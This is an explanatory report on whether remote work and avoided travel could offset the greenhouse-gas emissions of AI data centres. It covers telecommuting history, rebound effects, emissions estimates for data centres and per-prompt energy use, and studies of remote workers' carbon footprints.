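# Whether remote work and avoided travel could offset the emissions of AI computing

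## How computing could replace travel, and how the saving can be lost

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips in data centres, and making and powering those chips releases greenhouse gases. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, estimated that running AI data centres emitted the equivalent of 20.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and would emit 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies. If AI software makes it easier to work, meet or shop without travelling, people will burn less petrol and jet fuel, which could offset some or all of the emissions from computing. But AI could also raise emissions by making travel and goods cheaper. Researchers disagree about the net effect.

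Optimists expect avoided journeys, together with other savings, to outweigh the emissions of the computing. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, described this argument for AI applications in general and judged it largely hypothetical, with little quantitative analysis behind it. Pessimists answer that AI adds to emissions through its use as well as its computing. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, point to cheaper oil extraction, advertising that sells more goods, and efficiency gains that lower prices and so increase consumption. They accept that AI also has environmental benefits but object that the debate leaves out these harms. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make a similar case in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics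 Society.

A third group thinks the result depends on policy and on how people use the technology. In *The Impacts of Digitalised Daily Life on Climate Change*, Amanta, Kumar and colleagues argue that digital technology could greatly reduce energy use, but that in practice governments would have to steer it toward doing so. Long before the current AI boom, Patricia Mokhtarian, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, made a similar argument about telecommunications. In *The information highway*, she called the technology inherently neutral, able to help reduce travel but not on its own. This view is harder to refute than the other two because almost any result is compatible with it, so it is useful only when someone specifies which policies matter and by how much.

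### Telecommuting since the 1970s

Writers were speculating about replacing journeys with messages in the 1870s, when the telephone was new, according to Mokhtarian's *Telecommunications and Travel*, a survey of the field from around 2000. The idea became a research programme in the 1970s, largely through the work of the American physicist Jack Nilles.

In Archives of IT's *Jack Nilles Full Interview Transcript* (2022), Nilles traced the idea to a wasted overnight flight from Los Angeles to Washington. He was due to brief the Under-Secretary of the Air Force, whose office postponed and then cancelled the meeting. An encrypted video link to the Pentagon was one floor above his Los Angeles office, but only generals could use it. Later, an urban planner asked him why people who could put a man on the moon could not do something about traffic. His employer, the Aerospace Corporation, would not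 pay for research that needed sociologists and lawyers, so he took the project to the University of Southern California.

The National Science Foundation, which funds research for the US government, gave the university a grant in 1973. Nilles (2007), in *Some Historical Thoughts on the ee-Learning Renaissance*, wrote that the project studied to what extent one could send ideas around instead of people. He coined "telecommuting" because listeners lost interest when they heard the official title, which included the phrase "telecommunications/transportation trade-off". Harkness (1973) also studied the question, in *Telecommunications Substitutes For Travel*, for the US Department of Commerce that December.

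Nilles wanted a test in a real business and found an insurance company in Los Angeles that was losing about a third of its clerical staff every year. Most of the clerks lived ten or fifteen miles from the downtown headquarters. During the trial they worked at a centre near their homes rather than at home, because a modem of the time carried only about thirty characters a second and keeping a phone line open all day for each clerk would have cost too much. A minicomputer at the centre collected the day's typing and sent it to the company's mainframe overnight. After nine months, Nilles estimated that the company would gain four to five million dollars a year by continuing the arrangement.

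The company stopped anyway. By his account to Archives of IT, managers feared that a union would find small suburban offices easy to organise, one after another. A planner at the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, disliked the idea for the opposite reason, that scattered workers would be too hard to organise. (Nilles, in *The Original Report*, a short note on his company's website, gives a blander explanation: the president of the firm found the scheme too radical.)

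Nilles's main reason for this work was to save energy. He objected to a 4,000-pound car carrying one person fifteen or sixteen miles each way, every working day, and his case grew stronger when petrol ran out in the 1973 oil crisis. *Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoffs* (Nilles, Carlson and colleagues, 1974) discussed the possible effects on energy use, and a book followed in 1976. But the success Nilles describes is a business success, and the evidence for it is mostly his own account. The clerks kept working and the company stood to save money. What the clerks did with the car or the spare hour is a separate question, and most of the later debate is about it.

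Nilles thought the technology was good enough for many thousands of people to work remotely even in the 1970s. He said the obstacle was "between the ears of the management". His estimates of how many people did so are hard to reconcile. In 2007 he expected the United States to have at least 34 million teleworkers by the end of that year, but in 2022 he estimated that only ten to fifteen million people telecommuted reasonably often just before the pandemic. The two figures probably use different definitions, so totals of this kind need careful interpretation. Travel had not fallen by the end of the 1990s. Mokhtarian observed that the distance Americans drove per person was still growing then, after a decade in which mobile phones, e-mail and the internet had spread everywhere.

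### Substitution, complementarity and induced demand

Suppose an AI system lets an insurance office send half its staff home. The emissions from powering the system and making its chips are direct effects of AI computing. The car journeys that the staff no longer make are an indirect effect, because they change emissions outside the computing itself. Over some years, staff may also move further from the office, cafés near it may close, and bus routes may lose passengers. Economists call changes that spread through prices, incomes and locations economy-wide effects. Amanta and colleagues call them systemic, and give the example of telework changing where people want to live. They add that researchers generally consider the direct effects of digital technology small compared with the indirect ones. If that holds for AI, whether the indirect effects raise or lower emissions matters more than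 exactly how much electricity the data centres use.

Substitution occurs when a digital activity replaces a physical one, as when a video call replaces a flight. Complementarity occurs when the digital activity leads to more of the physical one, and Mokhtarian distinguishes two ways this can happen. The first is that contact leads to more contact, so a firm that finds a client online may fly staff out to meet them. The second is that information makes travel more efficient, and her example is airlines using the internet to sell seats that would have flown empty. Telecommunications can also modify a trip, for example by moving it to another hour, or leave travel unchanged. The same person can experience several of these effects at once.

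Not every video meeting replaces a journey, either. *Expansion of Relationships* points to meetings that nobody would have held if they had required travel, because the trip was too expensive or impractical. These meetings may well be worth having, but they save no fuel. They are induced demand, meaning activity that would not have happened without the technology.

Roads are the best-known case of induced demand. When telecommuters stop using a congested motorway, traffic moves faster, which attracts other drivers. Some switch from slower routes, some would otherwise have taken the bus, and some make trips they would otherwise have skipped. *Is Overall Travel Substitution Occurring?* cites an estimate from a 1993 US Department of Energy publication, based on data from 339 cities, that in the long run this new traffic would replace half of the vehicle miles that telecommuting removed from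 congested urban roads. By that estimate, if remote workers drive 100,000 fewer miles a day on a city's congested roads, total traffic there eventually falls by only 50,000 miles a day. A study that follows only the remote workers would count the full 100,000 miles as saved, because it would miss the added driving by other people.

### Rebound, from coal to AI

The general form of this worry comes from the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. Luccioni and colleagues relate his observation that industry burned more coal as it learned to use coal more efficiently. People found more uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Economists now speak of a rebound effect, the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people or firms do more of an activity once it takes less money or time. A rebound above 100 per cent, which leaves total energy use higher than before,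 is called backfire, and this is what people usually mean by Jevons's paradox.

Rebound can increase travel in several ways. In direct rebound, people do more of an activity because it has become cheaper. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of an AI logistics system that cuts the fuel each van uses and the time each parcel takes. Customers then order more often, and the vans cover more miles in total. In indirect rebound, people spend the savings on something else, as when a family spends less on petrol and puts the money towards a flight. Time rebound occurs when people use the time they save to travel. A worker who no longer commutes may spend the free hour driving to a gym or a shopping centre, and Mokhtarian raised the same possibility for the time saved by online shopping. Growth-driven rebound is the broadest type and the hardest to trace. If AI makes firms more productive, output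 and incomes rise, and so do freight and holiday travel, even among people whose own work AI has not affected. Kunkel and colleagues think this growth may cancel the efficiency gains altogether.

(The words can mislead here. "Direct rebound" is an indirect effect of AI, in the sense given earlier, since it takes place on the road and not in the data centre.)

Luccioni and colleagues' evidence for AI itself comes mainly from hardware. In 2024 the chip designer Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. That was over a million more than in 2023, although its chips had become more efficient. This is suggestive, but it does not show that efficiency caused the growth, because demand for AI was rising for many reasons. With less efficient chips, the world might have used even more electricity. Luccioni and colleagues also report that Google's data on users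 of its navigation service showed an average cut in emissions of 3.4 per cent, while other researchers concluded that automation in homes and workplaces raises resource use overall. They also note that forecasts made during the dot-com boom of runaway energy use by computers did not come true.

They are also fairly cautious about the Jevons paradox, citing criticism that it oversimplifies how efficiency, growth and behaviour affect one another. They treat it as holding under some conditions. Price is one of these, since policies that make a resource more expensive have in the past helped to contain some rebound effects. The paradox is therefore best treated as a possible result, and whether it occurs in a given case depends on how large the rebound is.

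### How much growth cancels a saving

The calculation is short. Let h be the share by which a technology cuts the energy needed for each unit of activity, such as a mile or a parcel, and let e be the share by which the activity then grows. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, write the resulting change in energy use, in slightly different symbols, as

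(1 − h)(1 + e) − 1

This equals zero, and energy use stays level, when e = h/(1 − h). If AI cuts the energy per delivery by 20 per cent, then h is 0.2 and the break-even growth in deliveries is 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. At least part of the saving remains if deliveries grow by less than that, but total energy use rises if they grow by more.

The growth in activity needed to cancel a saving rises faster than the saving itself. About 5.3 per cent more activity cancels a 5 per cent saving, but activity must double to cancel a 50 per cent saving. For example, someone who drives ten miles each way to an office five days a week travels 100 miles. If she starts working from home two days a week, she travels 60 miles, a saving of 40 per cent. Her weekly distance can then grow by 0.4/0.6, or 67 per cent, before the saving is gone. If hybrid work leads her to move to a cheaper house nearly seventeen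 miles from the office, she is back at 100 miles a week, with two fewer round trips.

Rebound figures can be confusing because the literature usually states them as a share of the saving lost, not as growth in activity. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles (2025)* describes a simulation in which energy efficiency improves by 5 per cent in all sectors, with a rebound of 30 per cent in the short run and 50 per cent in the long run. Energy use therefore falls by 3.5 per cent in the short run and 2.5 per cent in the long run, instead of the full 5 per cent.

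He and colleagues convert the rebound into growth in activity with e = hR/(1 − h), where e is the growth in activity, h is the efficiency gain and R is the rebound as a share of the saving. For a 20 per cent efficiency gain and a 50 per cent rebound, activity grows by 0.2 × 0.5/0.8, or 12.5 per cent. Energy use is then 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9 of what it was, a net saving of 10 per cent. Mistaking the 50 per cent rebound for growth in activity would give 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, a 20 per cent increase in energy use.

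| Growth in activity, after a 20 per cent efficiency gain | Change in energy use | Rebound, as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | −20 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 12.5 per cent | −10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 25 per cent | none | 100 per cent |
| 50 per cent | +20 per cent | 200 per cent |

This mistake is easy to make. He and colleagues use this formula for their sector estimates, and a strict conversion of the published rebound figures halves the estimated total.

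The formula has limits. It covers only activities that already existed, so He and colleagues add a separate term for wholly new services. It also requires h to be an energy saving, but much of the evidence on AI concerns time savings. They note that a clerk who finishes a report in half the time does not halve the office's heating, which runs all day regardless. Finally, the formula measures energy rather than emissions. Someone who gives up a petrol commute but heats the house all day with electricity may cause more or fewer emissions than before, depending on how the local electricity is generated.

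### Boundaries and counterfactuals

The choice of which effects a study counts, called its system boundary, can determine its result. If the study counts only commuting, remote work nearly always saves energy. Widening the boundary to the household adds daytime heating, extra errands and perhaps a bigger house with room for a home office. Widening it to the city also includes the extra driving by people who use the road space that commuters have freed up.

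Mokhtarian attributed researchers' conflicting findings to differences in what their studies covered. Studies of telecommuting alone had all found that it reduced travel, while the few that covered most of people's communication and travel appeared to find the reverse. She argued that narrow studies tend to capture substitution, where communication replaces travel, because it is usually quick and direct. They tend to miss complementarity, where communication generates more travel, because it is usually slower and less direct. Some of her colleagues considered the dispute settled in favour of complementarity. She leaned that way, but conceded that nobody could yet say how large the effect was. Estimates of the travel saved will also be too high if they treat each new telecommuter as a permanent one, since one study she cites found that the median spell of telecommuting lasted nine months.

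The widest boundary is not always best. Amanta and colleagues warn that uncertainty grows as the scope broadens, because cause and effect become harder to trace. Researchers can measure the miles people commute, but to account for where people choose to live over twenty years, they have to make many assumptions, each of which others can dispute.

Any saving from AI must also be measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. This is easy to get wrong because remote work is much older than AI. For example, an accountant who has worked from home three days a week since 2021 might now use AI to write the minutes of her video meetings. The AI uses electricity but does not change her commute. If her firm allows a fourth day at home because of the software, only that day is AI's contribution. Likewise, if 25 of every 100 working days in a city are remote, and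 24 would have been remote without AI, setting all 25 against the emissions of data centres overstates AI's contribution by a factor of 25.

There is reason to expect the true share to be modest. Mokhtarian found that once a technology is reasonably mature, its price or availability often no longer holds people back, and the remaining barriers are more likely to be psychological, social or institutional. Nilles made the same point about managers, and better software does little for an employee whose boss wants to see her at a desk. AI might weaken that barrier too, for instance by making it easier to follow the work of remote staff, but this needs separate evidence. Mokhtarian also cautions, from research on office relocation, that telecommunications often made a move possible while cheaper land or labour was the reason for it, so calling the technology the cause requires care.

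Buyers of carbon offsets face the same problem, known as additionality. They have to show that a forest or wind farm would not have existed without their money, and Luccioni and colleagues consider the difficulty of showing this a basic weakness of offsetting. The requirement also applies to harms. Delivery traffic was growing before AI planned the routes, so only the extra growth counts against AI. Separating AI's effect from what would have happened anyway requires data on which firms use AI, what they use it for, and what their emissions were beforehand, but companies tend to treat the details of their AI use as trade secrets.

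## What AI computing emits

Nobody meters AI's emissions directly, so researchers estimate them with an inventory of how much power each data centre draws, how many hours it runs, and how much carbon dioxide the power plants supplying it release. Xie and colleagues applied this method to a worldwide list of 9,946 facilities and put the emissions of AI data centres at 20.4 million tonnes in 2024.

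### From kilowatt-hours to kilograms

Where an operator reports a site's power, Xie and colleagues generally use that figure. Otherwise they estimate it from the number of server racks, the floor area or the number of AI chips. They multiply the power by the 8,760 hours in a year, then by a load factor (the average share of capacity in use), because sites do not always run at full power. They reduce the result further for new sites that are still filling up with servers. They then account for cooling and other overheads using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole building uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Finally, to estimate emissions, they multiply by the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

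Suppose an AI server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and averages 60 per cent of that over a day. For the other two factors, take a PUE of 1.2 and the US average of 0.3844 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, both of which Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, used to estimate the footprint of AI coding software. Then:

- the server uses 10 × 0.6 × 24 = 144 kilowatt-hours
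- the building uses 144 × 1.2 = 172.8 kilowatt-hours
- the power plants emit 172.8 × 0.3844 = 66 kilograms of carbon dioxide

These emissions depend heavily on where the server runs. At the carbon intensities Xie and colleagues quote, the same server would cause 1.2 kilograms of emissions a day in Sweden (7 grams per kilowatt-hour) and 96 kilograms in Poland (554 grams per kilowatt-hour).

The 66 kilograms exclude embodied emissions, which come from making the server and the building around it. Analysts include these by spreading the manufacturing emissions over the server's working life. Each tonne released in making a server adds about 0.9 kilograms a day if the server lasts three years, or 1.8 kilograms if the owner replaces it after eighteen months. A tonne or so of manufacturing emissions would barely change the daily figure in Poland but would roughly double it in Sweden.

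Xie and colleagues count only the emissions from running the data centres, not those from making the hardware or supplying fuel to the power plants.

### Data-centre totals and AI's share

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of estimates of AI's energy use, quotes both figures.

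The IEA has since updated its figures. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, and will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer, slightly higher projection of roughly 1,000 TWh under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. According to Evans's *IEA* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force, and leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them.

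The projection has barely moved, even though five technology companies alone invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that shortages of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips, and waits for grid connections, limit how fast anyone can build. The research firm Gartner expects faster growth, from a lower base of 447 TWh in 2025 to more than 1,200 TWh by 2030, according to figures Bahi quotes.

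Most of this electricity does not go to AI, but estimates of AI's share vary widely. Gartner attributes 31 per cent of 2026 consumption, or about 175 TWh, to servers optimised for AI. Xie and colleagues found only 57.2 TWh in 2024, or 14 per cent of the IEA's total for that year. Growth explains part of the gap. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but two years of growth at that rate would raise the lower figure to only about 129 TWh. The rest of the gap probably arises because Gartner counts AI servers in any data centre, while Xie and colleagues count whole buildings. A count of buildings can miss a cluster of AI chips inside an ordinary cloud data centre, and it can include non-AI electricity from a mixed-use building that qualifies. Xie and colleagues project about 250 TWh for 2030, roughly a quarter of the IEA's projected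 total.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts emissions from the electricity used by all data centres at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions from burning fuel. By Xie and colleagues' count, AI accounts for about a ninth of that. In its 2026 update, the IEA expects the total for all data centres to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, a quarter of the 1,400 million tonnes that it thinks widespread adoption of AI could avoid elsewhere.

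Data-centre emissions are easily mistaken for AI emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists published estimates for data centres around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes, depending on what each includes. It then uses 220 million tonnes as the starting emissions of the AI sector, more than ten times what Xie and colleagues found for AI four years later. Xie and colleagues left out hardware, which explains some of the difference, but surely not a factor of ten.

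About two thirds of AI's electricity use is in the United States. Xie and colleagues estimate that American AI data centres used 38.0 TWh of electricity and emitted 14.2 million tonnes in 2024, and project that they will use 177.3 TWh and emit 50.1 million tonnes in 2030. According to a government-laboratory estimate in Bahi's database, all American data centres together used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of national electricity consumption, and could use 325 to 580 TWh by 2028.

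Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, estimated that 403 of the largest American sites, which serve cloud computing as well as AI, used 68 to 99 TWh of electricity and emitted 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon in the form of carbon dioxide in the year to April 2025. The emissions estimate looks too high. It implies 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, against a national average of 370. Guidi and colleagues attribute the difference to the sites clustering in regions with dirtier power, but they also report that the sites get 38 per cent of their electricity from gas and 15 per cent from coal. At about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour for gas and 1,000 for coal, that mix would emit only about 300 grams. At the national average, their central estimate would fall from 45 million tonnes to about 30.

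### Emissions from making the hardware

Estimates of embodied emissions are scarcer. *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, by the computer scientist Vanderbauwhede, summarises his August 2026 model, which adds the embodied emissions from constructing a data centre and making its servers to the emissions from generating its electricity. Chip production accounts for most of the emissions from making the servers. He assumes that a server lasts three years, which he calls conservative because operators replace AI servers after eighteen months to two years.

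He ran the model on scenarios for data-centre growth from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey. In the IEA scenarios, annual emissions rise from about 150 million tonnes in 2020 to between 350 and 1,250 million in 2035, depending on the scenario and on how embodied emissions develop. He concludes that in the worst case across both sets, the growth that the industry promotes could use up the entire global carbon budget by 2040, with embodied emissions of the same order as those from electricity. The IEA scenarios can hardly produce that result, since even 1,250 million tonnes is under 4 per cent of today's emissions from burning fuel, so it presumably comes from McKinsey's much steeper growth.

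Vanderbauwhede treats these as scenarios and doubts that the demand behind them is real. The IEA curves he describes as AI expansion start at about 250 TWh in 2020 and cover all types of data centre, so his results are better read as a range for the whole sector than as AI's own emissions.

Some researchers attribute a larger share of emissions to producing hardware. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that, as data centres become more efficient, most emissions come from manufacturing and mining. This is plausible for a company with very clean electricity, as the Swedish server above suggests, but much less plausible for a data centre in Texas that burns gas on site.

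### Which power plants to count

Estimates of a data centre's emissions depend on the method used as well as on how much electricity it uses. The usual method multiplies its electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour. Guidi and colleagues assume that a plant generating 10 per cent of a region's power supplies 10 per cent of each data centre's demand. The marginal method instead counts the emissions from plants that run harder, or are built, because the data centre exists. If a grid gets half its power from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its average is 200 grams. But if the nuclear plants already run at full output and gas meets any extra demand, a new data centre causes 400 grams of emissions for each kilowatt-hour it uses.

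In principle, AI's marginal emissions are the right figure to compare with avoided journeys, because both are measured against what would have happened otherwise. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a grid over ten years without AI. Vanderbauwhede argues that power companies are keeping fossil plants open, and building new ones, in anticipation of demand from AI. If so, the marginal emissions are high, but his totals do not capture this effect because he calculates them from the world's average carbon intensity.

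The link between computing and emissions is clear when a data centre has new gas plants on its own site. American developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own turbines. Xie and colleagues calculate that AI data centres in Texas would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. A cleaner grid would reduce that to 10 million, but on-site gas would raise it again to 16 million. These numbers depend on announced plans, many of which may fail. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of such projects in the United States had started clearing land or building.

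Technology companies also buy clean power, and they signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Under one accounting method, a company that buys enough wind power to match its electricity use can report almost no emissions from that electricity. Xie and colleagues ignore such contracts and count what the local grid emits. As with carbon offsets, a contract lowers emissions only if it adds clean power that would not have been generated without it, a condition called additionality. The trade association techUK says that the contracts do bring extra clean capacity onto the grid. That will be true of some, but a contract for the output of an existing wind farm changes little except who can claim the power.

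Estimates for Britain differ widely because they make different assumptions about clean power. The government's technology department estimated that 11.2 gigawatts of AI computing would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes in 2035. In a March 2026 analysis for Carbon Brief, *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher*, Gabbatiss pointed out that this implied less than 2 grams per kilowatt-hour, although the government's target for the grid in 2030 is 50. He assumed that the sites would run at 90 per cent of capacity, using about 88 TWh a year, and that gas power emits 0.4 million tonnes per TWh. If gas supplied 5 per cent of the electricity, emissions would be around 2 million tonnes. If gas supplied most of it, emissions could exceed 30 million tonnes, and could reach up to 70 million if developers also built all the projects that have financial commitment.

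The upper figures are extreme cases. They would occur only if Britain ran a huge new industry mainly on gas, and some of the projects are not for AI. But even on a much milder assumption of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, 88 TWh would release 4.4 million tonnes, about thirty times the government's maximum. Xie and colleagues separately project 0.7 million tonnes from British AI data centres as early as 2030. After Carbon Brief asked about the government's analysis, the department deleted it and said it was updating the modelling.

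The department would not explain its method, and operators also rarely disclose what a building is for. Xie and colleagues found specific public evidence of AI equipment at only 181 of the 451 candidate sites they examined, and classified other sites from signs such as dense racks and liquid cooling. The true uncertainty is much wider than their published range for 2024, 19.3 to 21.0 million tonnes, because that range leaves out possible errors in the grid's carbon intensity and in the choice of which sites count as AI.

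### Energy per prompt and per agent task

Published figures for the energy used by a single chatbot answer differ by a factor of a hundred, largely because some cover only the AI chips while others include the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling. A 2023 estimate for a ChatGPT request was about 3 watt-hours. In 2025, Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, or 0.10 counting only the active chips. Bahi collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the whole server plus the building's overheads. The last column below converts his central values to carbon dioxide at the US average used earlier.

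| Task | Watt-hours | Multiple of a short answer | Grams of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Question about a very long text | 40 | 118 | 15 |
| Short video clip | 124 | 365 | 48 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 441 | 58 |

The figure for ordinary chat services, in the first row, is the best supported because five independent estimates agree to within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure depends almost entirely on one modelling study. For coding agents, which are AI programs that write and test software over many steps, analysts multiplied token counts from usage logs by an assumed energy per token. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

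Estimates of a coding agent's energy use can depend heavily on whether they count the text the model rereads. Vartziotis and colleagues logged one engineer's use of the coding agent Claude Code over ten weeks and 752 tasks. At every step, the agent's model uses the whole conversation so far. The system stores the results of earlier reading to avoid processing the text again from scratch, but the model must still go through this stored material to produce each new token. For every token it wrote, the model went back over about 260 stored ones. A standard estimator that counts only the output gave about 10 kilowatt-hours for the ten weeks. Counting the rereading as well raised the estimate to about 250 kilowatt-hours.

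The two methods give 13 and 330 watt-hours per task, with Bahi's 150 in between. For the engineer's ten weeks, they give about 4 and 96 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for conversations this long. However, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) gives some independent reason to think that agents use a lot of energy. In its tests, an agent working one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per token of output as a fully loaded server answering many requests at once. This is partly because the chips sit idle while the agent runs other software.

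The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. Yet total consumption keeps rising. A 90 per cent cut in energy per task saves nothing once people do ten times as many tasks. Growth in users alone would not cancel that saving, since the major providers reported about three times as many active users over the past year.

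Changes in what people ask AI to do can outweigh gains in efficiency. Agents have increased the length of the median prompt from roughly 1,000 tokens to 68,000, according to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026). An office worker who sends twenty short questions a day uses 6.8 watt-hours. If she also gives a coding agent one task a day, her total rises to about 157 watt-hours. If both kinds of use then became ten times more efficient, she would still use 15.7 watt-hours a day, more than twice the original amount.

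It is unclear how much of this is rebound, since people use agents partly for work that chatbots could not do. Either way, the total energy use becomes large when many people use agents. By Bahi's figures, a billion people who each gave an agent one task a day would use about 55 TWh a year, nearly as much as Xie and colleagues found for all the world's AI data centres in 2024.

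## Calculated carbon footprints of remote workers

Whether working at home can offset the emissions of AI computing depends first on how much it reduces a worker's own emissions. Researchers usually calculate this by adding up emissions from five sources: commuting, other travel, the worker's share of the office, home energy use, and devices and internet use. They then compare the totals for on-site, hybrid and fully remote workers.

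Sepanta, Sirati and O’Brien (2024), in *Quantifying the net impact of hybrid work on greenhouse gas emissions*, did this for the Canadian government, using a survey of federal staff. The 1,509 employees whose answers they kept had described their homes and filled in a travel diary for their latest office day, their latest remote day or both. Sepanta and colleagues estimated home energy from computer simulations and took office emissions from the department that manages the buildings. For the region around Ottawa, over a year of 231 working days, they got these totals:

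| Kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a year | On site | Three remote days a week | Fully remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting and other travel | 1,806 | 1,020 | 605 |
| Home | 3,979 | 4,058 | 3,838 |
| Office | 416 | 297 | 178 |
| Internet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6,202 | 5,376 | 4,621 |

Fully remote work saves about 1.6 tonnes a year here, or 25 per cent. In Quebec it saves 1.3 tonnes, but that is 64 per cent, because homes there run on very clean electricity and add only about 40 kilograms to the total. Percentages in this literature are hard to interpret without knowing what the total includes.

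Fewer than 20 respondents worked on site all week, so Sepanta and colleagues estimated the on-site column partly by scaling hybrid workers' office days up to a full week. Hybrid workers tend to live farther from the office, which probably makes the saving from remote work look too large. The home emissions in the last column are lower because remote workers lived in apartments more often, so that difference is not a saving from remote work. If they had lived in the same types of homes as their colleagues, they would have saved about 1.3 tonnes rather than 1.6.

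### The Microsoft study

Tao, Yang and colleagues (2023) made a similar calculation for the United States in *Climate mitigation potentials of teleworking are sensitive to changes in lifestyle*. They combined Microsoft's data on its employees with national surveys of time use, household travel and home energy, and compared six working patterns, from five days on site to five days at home.

One remote day a week cut a worker's footprint by only 2 per cent. Two to four days cut it by 11 to 29 per cent, and working entirely from home cut it by 54 per cent. (The abstract has "up to 58%". Tao and colleagues do not explain the difference in the article, but 54 per cent is the result under their standard assumptions, and 58 is presumably the top of a range. The lower figure is the one to use.)

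The fifth day at home therefore saves almost as much as the first four together, most likely because of office space. Fengqi You, a Cornell engineer and co-author, told Skeptical Science's *Take this to HR* that someone who stays at home one day a week still uses her office space for the other 80 per cent of the week, so she is unlikely to share it. A fully remote worker can give up her desk, and she also avoids the commute, which is longer for hybrid workers than for on-site workers.

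Travel for other purposes did not fall. It made up 31 per cent of an on-site worker's emissions and 79 per cent of a remote worker's. If these shares refer to the same totals as the 54 per cent cut, a remote worker emits 46 kilograms for every 100 kilograms that an on-site worker emits. Other travel would then account for 31 kilograms of the on-site worker's emissions and 36 of the remote worker's, while all remaining emissions would fall from 69 kilograms to 10.

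Much of that drop comes from office energy, which was the largest source of emissions for on-site and hybrid workers. This is partly because Microsoft's staff have reasonable public transport and so emit less than most Americans when they commute. The result might not apply to a firm whose staff all drive. It might not last at Microsoft either, since Tao and colleagues found that with cleaner office energy, someone who worked from home only a day or so a week could emit more than someone who came in every day. By comparison, switching to an electric car cut workers' footprints by 13 to 19 per cent.

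They also counted devices, networks and data centres, and found that remote work changed these emissions too little to matter. They concluded that people should pay less attention to IT and more to commuting, office space and clean power for offices. This conclusion is convenient for Microsoft, which sells software and cloud services. Five of the seven authors were Microsoft employees with substantial holdings of its stock, and the lead author did part of the work as an intern there. They disclose these ties, but Microsoft keeps the raw employee data confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

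Still, the Canadian study, done for a government rather than a software company, supports the same conclusion. Internet use accounted for one kilogram of the 6,202-kilogram total.

### Heating a home for one person

Emissions from home energy use are harder to estimate. Shi, Sorrell and Foxon (2023), of the University of Sussex, estimated them for England in *The impact of teleworking on domestic energy use and carbon emissions*. They ran the government's standard energy model for dwellings on about 400,000 homes, assuming that a remote worker heats for one to three extra hours a day, to between 19 and 21 degrees. For someone at home five days a week, heating one room adds 143 to 287 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, and heating the whole home adds 364 to 744 kilograms. The label on the larger figures is ambiguous, but this reading matches how the paper uses them in its totals. Lighting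 and a laptop add only about 24 kilograms.

They then added estimates of travel emissions from a national survey. Compared with people who never worked at home, those who did so three to five days a week emitted 0 to 4 per cent more in total if they heated one room, and 6 to 17 per cent more if they heated the whole home. People who worked at home one or two days a week emitted 24 to 30 per cent more, almost entirely because of longer commutes and extra trips. If heat pumps replaced gas boilers, people who worked at home three to five days a week would emit between 3 per cent less and 2 per cent more than those who never did.

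These results seem to conflict with the Canadian ones mainly because of travel, not heating. In the English data, frequent remote workers had travel emissions only about 6 per cent lower than other people's, whereas the gap in the Canadian study was 66 per cent. Sepanta and colleagues compared travel on working days and built their on-site week from hybrid workers' office days, while the English figures cover all travel and compare different groups of people. The heating estimates matter so much in England because the travel saving is so small.

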